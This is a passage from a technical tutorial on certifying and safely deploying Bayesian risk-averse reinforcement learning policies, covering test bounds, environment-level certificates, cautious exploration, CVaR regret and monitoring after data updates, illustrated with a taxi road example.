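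The binomial bound also assumes that the company chose the policy before the test. Suppose that it tests 20 policies, each with a failure rate just above 1%, in 299 separate trials each, and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the allowed error by 20 corrects for this, but each policy then needs 597 trials without a failure. The usual alternative is to choose the policy on one set of data and test only that policy on another. In Bayesian theory, no correction is necessary if the prior is right, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. If the prior is wrong, choosing the best-looking of many policies tends to favour those whose performance the prior overestimates.

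### When the assumptions fail

The Beta(1, 99) prior saves about a hundred trials because it is equivalent to adding 98 failure-free trials to the uniform prior. A company could defend it if comparable policies had such a record. If the prior is just a hopeful guess, the test is weaker than it appears, because a policy with a failure rate slightly above 1% completes 200 trials without a failure about 13% of the time, not 5%.

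Uniform priors aren't neutral either. Suppose an episode consists of passing ten junctions, and the agent puts a uniform prior on the failure probability at each junction instead of on $q$. Before seeing any data, it expects a complete episode to succeed with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 0.1%. After 298 perfect episodes, it estimates a failure rate of 3.3%, while an agent with a uniform prior on $q$ estimates 0.33% from the same data. In an MDP with hundreds of states, a flat prior on every row can therefore imply strong beliefs about the policy, so a designer should check the failure rate implied by the prior before adding data.

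One response is a bound that stays valid when the prior is wrong. In 2010, Mahdi Milani Fard and Joelle Pineau derived such "PAC-Bayesian" bounds for reinforcement learning with finitely many states. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a guarantee with an error and a confidence level. The better the prior, the tighter the bound. A designer can use the bound to decide whether to trust the posterior or the raw data.

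Errors in the model class are harder to notice. For example, the earlier model of the central road that left out each day's traffic put the chance of two failures in a row at 1% instead of 3.25%. With more data, the credible regions shrink around the wrong answer, and planning for the worst case inside them offers no protection.

Testing the finished policy would reveal this error, because real trips include real traffic, but the trials have to be independent. Trials on the same day share any conditions that last all day, so together they sample those conditions only once. Suppose that 10% of days have heavy traffic, and that a policy fails half the time in heavy traffic and never in normal traffic, so its overall failure rate is 5%. If the company runs all 299 trials on one day, the policy has a 90% chance of passing, which is the chance that traffic is normal that day. If each trial takes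 place on a different day, the chance of passing is less than one in a million.

The credible-region bounds, by contrast, are valid however the unknowns are connected, because they add up the error probabilities of the regions. Lobo and colleagues name the neglect of correlations between states and actions as their method's main limitation, but this neglect only makes the bound more conservative.

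Finally, the guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same. If 5% of later episodes take place in conditions that never occurred in the trials, a policy with a certified rate of 1% may fail in up to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 5.95% of episodes. More trials in the old conditions reduce $\varepsilon$ and the doubt $\delta$, but not the 5% added by the new conditions. The certificate also lapses if the company retrains the policy, because it covers only the policy that was tested.

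### Certificates for unseen environments

Sometimes a company knows in advance that the environment will vary. A delivery drone meets different winds every day, and a policy that works in today's wind may not work in tomorrow's. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each set of conditions as a draw from an unknown distribution of environments. They certify a policy for the next draw without a prior:

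1. Collect sample environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn a policy from the training set by any method.
3. In each verification environment, record many episodes and compute a range for every transition probability. The ranges contain the true environment with a confidence of 99.99%.
4. Compute the policy's worst expected performance within those ranges, and state the lowest result over all verification environments as the guaranteed level.

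The remaining risk is the probability that performance in a new environment falls below the guaranteed level. Each environment now plays the role that a single trial played before. If the performance in each of 300 verification environments were known exactly, the risk at 99% confidence would be at most 1.5%, because $(1-0.015)^{300}$ is about 0.01. But each performance is only estimated to lie within a range. If each range has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 300 is wrong is about 3%, more than the 1% allowed for the entire certificate. The paper's main theorem therefore allows a few ranges to be wrong and raises the risk bound to compensate.

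With 300 verification environments, the risk bound was 2.7% in five of the six test problems, and the measured risks in those five were between 0.2% and 0.5%. For the drone, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target safely was 71.0%, and the true probability in the worst verification environment was 71.1%. A company can get a higher guaranteed level by ignoring the worst few environments, but leaving out ten raised the drone's risk bound to 7.5% and its measured risk to 5.7%.

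Part of this precision comes from recording up to a million episodes in each environment, which is only realistic in a simulator. The certificate therefore covers the simulator's distribution of winds, and whether it holds for a real drone depends on how well the simulator matches the weather.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy many times in each sampled environment instead of modelling the environment. They compute a lower confidence limit on the policy's average performance in each environment and combine the limits into one certificate. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method also works for robots with continuous states.

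Their introductory example is a robot that has to take five steps without slipping. Each environment has its own slip probability $p$, so the chance of success is $(1-p)^5$. They sampled 250 environments and ran the policy 1,000 times in each. At 99% confidence, the certified share of environments in which the policy reaches a given success rate was close to the true share, which one can calculate in this example. Precision is also limited because the success rate in each environment is estimated from a finite number of runs. At 99.99% confidence, for instance, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees a success rate of at least about 83% after 900 successes in 1,000 runs.

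Performance in these certificates is again an average over episodes within each environment. Suppose a certificate guarantees a success rate of at least 95% in at least 97% of environments. Even if it is correct, the probability that a single run in a new environment fails can be as high as 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03, or nearly 8%. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the two nested probabilities in such guarantees. It notes that the inner one, the share of cases in which the requirement may fail, can be undesirable in some safety-critical applications, where designers may want the requirement to hold in every case.

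Both certificates assume that the sampled environments and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. A taxi company that tests its policy on 250 randomly chosen days can infer how the policy will perform on another random day in the same city. It can infer little about a city where its taxis have never driven, because it hasn't sampled from a distribution of cities.

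## Risk while the agent goes on learning

A certificate covers one fixed policy, but many agents keep learning after deployment. Each batch of data changes the posterior, which changes how cautious a risk measure over models makes the agent. This caution fades faster in states the agent visits more often, but a cautious agent tends to avoid the states it knows least about.

### How fast the caution fades

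Wang and Zhou derived the rate in 2025 for the Bayesian-risk MDP with CVaR in every backup. Take a fixed policy $\pi$ and $N$ observed transitions, of which a share $\bar n_s$ starts in state $s$. Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's true value and $\hat V^\pi$ the value that the Bayesian-risk Bellman equation gives. Converted to the tail level $\alpha$, their Theorem 1 states that for large $N$

$$\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)\big(\hat V^\pi-V^\pi\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(-\gamma c_\alpha\sigma,\ \operatorname{diag}(\gamma^2\sigma^2)\big),\qquad \sigma_s^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(V^\pi(s')\mid s\big)}{\bar n_s}.$$

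The mean is negative, so on average the computed value lies below the true one. The theorem has the right sign, but equation (7), the expansion printed after it, puts a minus sign in front of this negative term, which would place the computed value above the true one. The multiplier $c_\alpha$ is the height of the standard normal density at its $\alpha$-quantile, divided by $\alpha$. For the worst 10%, the quantile is −1.28 and the density there is 0.1755, so $c_{0.1}=1.755$.

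Suppose the central road is clear, slow or jammed with true probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that these next states are worth 10, 6 and 0. The next value then has a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The table shows how much CVaR at 0.1 deducts from the mean in one backup, before discounting.

| Observed trips on this road | Standard deviation of the estimated mean | Average deduction |
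|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Collecting four times as much data halves the amount by which the reported value is too low. The matrix $I-\gamma P^\pi$ accounts for how deductions build up over time. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same spread in every state, the reported value would be about 5.0 too low after 100 observations per state and 2.5 too low after 400. A company shouldn't mistake this rise of 2.5 for an improvement, because the policy hasn't changed.

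Song and colleagues prove the same kind of theorem for a posterior quantile, with 1.28 in place of 1.755 at level 0.1. When only one state is uncertain, this gives the quantile a frequentist meaning, because the computed value exceeds the truth in about 10% of large data sets. With CVaR, it does so in about 4%. With ten equally important uncertain states, the deductions for each state add up while the random errors partly cancel, so the quantile version exceeds the truth in only about one data set in 40,000.

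Both theorems require the policy to keep visiting every state, and both apply to large samples. Wang and Zhou checked theirs on a 16-state version of Frozen Lake with between 10,000 and a million transitions, and the normal approximation improved as the data grew. Their earlier bound, published in 2023, holds for finite samples but shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations. With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and a tail level of 0.1, it stays above the largest possible gap until every relevant action has more than 15 billion observations.

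Aleatoric risk doesn't shrink as the agent gathers data. After any number of trips, the next value on the central road still has a standard deviation of 3.16, and the worst tenth of trips still end in a jam. With enough data, the Bayesian-risk MDP therefore becomes an ordinary risk-neutral planner, unless its inner layer has a second risk measure.

### Learning from data that others collect

In the simplest arrangement, someone else decides which data arrive. A taxi company's drivers might choose their own roads while a planner learns in the background from their trips. Wang and Zhou designed their 2023 version of Q-learning for this case. With each new batch of observations, the algorithm does the following:

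1. It adds the new transitions to the Dirichlet counts.
2. For each state and action, it computes one Bayesian-risk backup with VaR or CVaR, using fresh draws from the posterior.
3. It moves the stored value of that action part of the way towards the number from step 2.
4. After a few such updates, it keeps the stored values as the starting point for the next batch.

The algorithm never has to solve a complete planning problem between batches. VaR and CVaR estimates from few draws are biased, so the algorithm adds a draw for an action whenever an update brings no new data about that action. When an update does bring new data, the algorithm removes a draw, down to a fixed minimum.

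With suitable step sizes, the stored values converge, but their limit depends on how often the drivers use each road. The limit is based on a road's true probabilities if they keep using it forever, but if they stop after three trips, it is based on the posterior from those trips and still includes the full deduction for uncertainty. The values converge to those of the true environment only if the drivers try every action in every state infinitely often.

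Wang and Zhou tested the method on a coin-guessing game and an inventory problem. The method's policies had higher average values and varied less than those of two distributionally robust methods. The robust methods never updated their uncertainty sets, so part of the advantage comes from updating. The risk-averse policies had lower average values than those of a risk-neutral version that also updated its posterior, but they varied less.

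### Why a cautious agent may never learn

An agent that collects its own data faces a conflict. Suppose the ring road always returns 6, and there is a new road the agent has never tried. The new road also returns the same amount on every trip, but the agent doesn't know that amount and considers all values between 0 and 10 equally likely. One trip would reveal it.

An agent that uses the 0.2-quantile values the new road at 2, and one that uses CVaR at 0.2 values it at 1. Either agent takes the ring road, learns nothing about the new one, and makes the same choice the next day. The large-sample theorems don't help, because neither agent ever observes the new road. Yet the new road has a 40% chance of being better, and an agent that knew its value would earn 0.8 more per trip on average.

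Even a risk-neutral agent doesn't try the new road if it ignores the value of learning, because the road's posterior mean is 5. Song and colleagues found the same in RiverSwim, a row of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. In the ten-state version, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start. Their regret, the total expected value they lost by not following the best policy, grew in proportion to time. In the six-state version, the 0.5-quantile agent reached the far end more often, while the 0.1-quantile agent still stayed near the start.

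### The worst of several draws

The 2025 algorithm of Wang and Zhou gets some exploration from randomness. At the start of each episode, the agent draws $n=\lceil1/\alpha\rceil$ models from the posterior and solves the Bayesian-risk Bellman equation with the CVaR over these draws. It then follows the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps and updates the posterior. At $\alpha=1$ it draws one model, which makes the algorithm the same as Strens's posterior sampling from 2000, often called Thompson sampling. At $\alpha=0.1$ it draws ten, and the CVaR at that level is the lowest of the ten values.

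The agent tries the new road only if all its draws for that road are above 6. With one draw, the probability of this is 40%. With five draws, it is about 1%, so the agent waits about 98 episodes on average. With ten, it waits about 9,500. The risk level also determines how much the agent explores.

Wang and Zhou bound the regret for contextual bandits, which are problems where the agent sees some information, takes one action and starts again. After $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round goes to zero. But the bound contains the factor $(4\sqrt\pi e)^{1+1/\alpha}$, which grows rapidly as $\alpha$ falls and is about $10^{14}$ at $\alpha=0.1$. The proof also requires the agent to widen its posterior artificially, and in the experiments the agent did much worse with this change than without it.

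For problems with many steps, they prove a bound only for a variant that adds an exploration bonus. Song and colleagues object that such a bonus is largest when data are scarce, which is when the agent is supposed to be careful.

Wang and Zhou also bound a second kind of regret, which is measured against the action with the highest CVaR under the agent's current beliefs. An agent that always took that action would have no regret of this kind, even if it never tried the new road, so a low value isn't evidence that the agent is learning.

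The experiments with conventional regret are more informative. In a bandit problem with ten actions, tail levels of 0.5 and 0.2 gave lower regret than Thompson sampling. At a tail level of 0.1, regret was the lowest for roughly the first 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. Caution helped while data were scarce but later kept the agent from finding better actions.

In a version of Frozen Lake, a player who falls into a hole escapes at each step with an unknown probability. The best of the four tail levels tested was 0.01 when this probability was 0.1, and 0.2 when it was 0.6 or 0.8. When holes are easy to leave, the agent loses little by falling into one and learning this. The right level of caution therefore depends on the escape probability, which the agent doesn't know at first. Stricter levels also took longer to compute, at 253 seconds for 0.01 and 34 for 0.1, compared with 10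 for Thompson sampling.

### A schedule for the quantile

Song and colleagues vary the caution over time instead. They use the fact that a posterior quantile above 0.5 has the opposite effect from one below it. It raises the value of actions the agent knows little about, so the same formula can produce either caution or curiosity. In the $k$-th round of learning, the quantile level for state $s$ and action $a$ is

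$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\delta\,r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\ \underline\alpha\Big\}.$$

Here $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$ divided by the average over all pairs, with unvisited pairs counted as visited once. The designer chooses the lowest level $\underline\alpha$ and the sensitivity $\delta$. In each round the agent updates its posterior, computes these levels, solves the Bayesian-risk MDP with them and follows the resulting policy. The round ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it lasts ten steps on average.

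With $\delta=1$ and $\underline\alpha=0.2$, the levels are:

| Visits compared with the average | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Three times | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the agent is already strongly optimistic by round 10 about any action it has neglected, which is surprising for a method meant to be careful early on. In the two-road example, it takes the ring road in the first round and tries the new road in the second. With $\delta=10$, it would wait until about the sixth round, after some 50 trips. The early caution therefore depends largely on $\delta$.

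The regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of the order of $\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but one term of the bound is proportional to $\delta$, so a higher $\delta$ loosens the bound. When exploration is the main concern, Song and colleagues suggest $\delta=1/\sqrt{SA}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, which brings the bound close to the best known rates. In the six-state RiverSwim, this $\delta$ is 0.29, and the quantile for a state-action pair with an average number of visits never falls below 0.70, so the agent is hardly ever cautious.

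In both RiverSwim problems, the adaptive method had lower regret than posterior sampling and reached the far end earlier. A second test used a version of Frozen Lake with a shortcut that leads into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Posterior sampling sometimes drew a model in which this route looked safe, so it took the shortcut, and the quantile methods had lower regret. Among the fixed quantile levels, where lower is more cautious, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

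### Bonuses and planning ahead

An exploration bonus rewards the agent directly for visiting what it doesn't know. The usual method adds the bonus to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace part of the reward estimate instead:

$$r'=(1-u)\,\hat r+u\,E,\qquad u=\frac{E}{E_{\max}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the posterior mean reward and $E$ measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that $E=1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, that $E_{\max}=1$ and that the estimated reward is 0.2. After 4 visits, $E$ and $u$ are both 0.5, so the agent plans with a reward of 0.35. An added bonus would give 0.7. After 100 visits the two figures are 0.19 and 0.30. The mixture gives little weight to an estimate while it is still unreliable, and Ma and Lee prove that its regret grows at nearly the lowest possible rate over long periods.

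On the standard Chain test, their method had an average return of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for planning with the posterior mean. On another test, Loop, planning with the posterior mean did much worse than their method, with 233 against 395. These agents are risk-neutral, and they seek out the uncertainty that a cautious agent avoids.

A bonus also depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a problem with two actions in which the prior is confidently wrong about which one is better. The computed uncertainty is then so small that the agent is likely to repeat the worse action forever and never collect the data that would contradict its prior.

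A Bayes-adaptive planner explores without a bonus. Trying the new road loses 1 on average on the first trip and gains 0.8 on each later one, so a risk-neutral planner tries it if at least three trips remain. In 60% of cases the new road is worse than the ring road, and trying it loses up to 6 on one trip with no later gain. At any tail level of 0.6 or below, the CVaR of the total return averages over only these cases, so a planner that maximizes it never tries the new road, however many trips remain. At a level of 0.7, the planner tries it if more than 36 trips remain.

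| Approach | When the agent tries the new road |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean without a bonus | Never |
| Fixed 0.2-quantile or CVaR at 0.2 | Never |
| One posterior draw per episode | After 2.5 episodes on average |
| Worst of ten draws per episode | After about 9,500 episodes on average |
| Adaptive quantile, δ = 1 | In the second round |
| Added bonus | At once, if the bonus exceeds 1 |
| Bayes-adaptive planning, mean return | At once, if at least three trips remain |
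| Bayes-adaptive planning, CVaR at 0.2 of the total | Never |

In the last row, the agent plans correctly for its objective. Over 1,000 trips, it gives up a 40% chance of gaining 2,000 on average to avoid a single loss of at most 6, because the gain doesn't affect its objective. A company that finds this absurd probably wants to limit its losses from exploration, which is a different objective from maximising the CVaR of its total earnings.

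### Exploring within a risk limit

One way to limit the cost is to let the agent explore freely except where the danger seems too high. *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* (2022) proposed such a method, with the aim of keeping safety violations bounded at any point during learning. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, extend it. The agent can recognise unsafe states within a certain distance, as a robot with sensors might, but doesn't know exactly where its actions will take it. Before acting, it estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps:

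1. The agent gives every unsafe state a risk of 1. It then works backwards from the end of the $m$ steps, using the posterior mean transition probabilities and assuming that it will always take the action that seems safest from then on.
2. It estimates the variance of this risk from the Dirichlet variances and covariances, weighted by how strongly the risk depends on each transition probability.
3. It combines the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ through Cantelli's inequality, which states that a random variable exceeds $\mu+\lambda$ with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$. For 90% confidence, $\lambda=3\sigma$.

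Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has tried one action 18 times without an accident and another 198 times with 9 accidents. Both actions have an estimated accident risk of 5%, but the standard deviations are 4.8% and 1.5%, so the inequality gives upper limits of 19% and 10% at 90% confidence. If the agent may accept a risk of at most 15%, it can take the second action but not the first. The inequality is conservative, since the exact 90% limit for the first action is 11%, which the agent could have accepted.

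The two actions also show how apparent risk from sparse data differs from a real hazard. The first action may be perfectly safe, and more trials would lower its limit, but the second has a risk of about 5% that no amount of data will remove. An agent whose risk measure covers only the posterior will eventually weigh that 5% against the reward like any other expected loss. If an accident is unacceptable, the designer has to constrain the risk itself and keep that constraint after the model uncertainty has gone.

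The method's mean and variance are approximations based on the agent's posterior, so a wrong prior can make a dangerous action look acceptable. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that takes a 1% risk of an accident in each of 1,000 decisions will have about ten accidents on average. A company that can tolerate only one has to set a much lower limit per decision or stop the exploration early. If even one accident is too many, the missing data have to come from a simulator, better sensors or supervised trials.

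### The unlucky learner

An agent can also explore sensibly and still be misled by its early data. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study how much such an agent loses. They consider all the ways learning could go, including which model is true and which data the agent sees, and average the regret over the worst $\alpha$ share of cases, where regret is highest.

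Their lower bound comes from a problem with three states. In each episode, the agent chooses one of $A$ actions, which leads to a good or a bad state for the remaining $H-1$ steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step. One action reaches it with a probability slightly above 1/2, and all the others with exactly 1/2. If the difference is small enough, then in at least a share $\alpha$ of cases the data look so much as if all actions were equal that the agent chooses the best one at most about half of the time. After $K$ episodes and for $\alpha$ below 1/4, the average regret in the worst $\alpha$ share of cases is at least

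$$\min\Big\{\frac{(H-1)K}{8},\ \frac{H-1}{2\sqrt6}\sqrt{AK\log\frac{1}{4\alpha}}\Big\}.$$

This holds for every algorithm, even one that knows the prior. With ten steps per episode, five actions and 1,000 episodes, the values are:

| Share of unluckiest learners | Lower bound on their average regret | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 124 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 233 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 305 | 0.31 |

The bound rises slowly as the tail gets smaller, and is only about 2.5 times as high for the unluckiest learner in a thousand as for the unluckiest in ten. Four times as many episodes would double the total loss but halve the loss per episode, so bad luck in learning matters less over time.

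For the upper bound, Bongole and colleagues use an existing algorithm that explores optimistically and doesn't need a prior. A limit on its regret holds with high probability in every model, so it also holds on average under any prior. For a fixed number of states, the upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the number of steps, actions and episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ in the tail level. The constants are so large that, in the example, the agent must complete more than four billion episodes before the upper bound falls below the largest possible regret. The results therefore show how the loss scales, but a company can't use them to predict its own loss.

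Low tail regret doesn't guarantee safety either. Regret compares the expected values of policies, so it leaves out bad luck within an episode. It also adds up losses regardless of when they occur, so an optimistic algorithm may try a dangerous action early and still satisfy the bound by performing well over the next million episodes.

### After each batch of data

A company with a learning agent should repeat four calculations when new data arrive, and their order matters:

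1. Compare the new data with what the old posterior predicted. After an update, the posterior has already adapted to the data and is less likely to reveal a conflict.
2. Update the posterior and estimate the current policy's expected return from new draws, along with a low quantile. Song and colleagues do this in their Frozen Lake test, where they track the return that the policy in use exceeds with posterior probability 0.9.
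3. Recalculate the risk from chance. It doesn't shrink with data, and the estimate can rise if the environment turns out to be more random than expected.
4. Solve for a new policy, and recalculate the limits for dangerous actions.

Suppose a policy has completed 298 trips without a failure. With a uniform prior, the company is 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%. Three of the next 100 trips then fail. The probability that the true rate exceeds 1% rises from 5% to 43%, so the company can no longer make its original claim, even though the updated posterior mean of 1.0% may look acceptable.

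The first calculation is a stronger reason for concern. Under the posterior before the update, the probability of three or more failures in 100 trips was only 1.5%. The company may have been unlucky, or the traffic may have changed. If the traffic has changed, the 298 earlier successes are no longer relevant, and the failure rate estimated from the new trips alone is about 4%. Combining the old and new data would hide most of this increase.

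A single surprise of this size doesn't prove that anything has changed, because if every batch had a 1.5% chance of producing one, about a quarter of series of 20 batches would contain at least one. But such a surprise is a good reason to suspend the policy and investigate, particularly if failures are expensive. The company should withdraw the policy if the low quantile of its return falls below the promised level, if a dangerous action exceeds its risk limit, or if the data keep contradicting the model. Finding a better policy is a weaker reason to withdraw the current one, because the replacement hasn't been tested yet. Until it has, the company needs a tested alternative to fall back on, such as the ring road.
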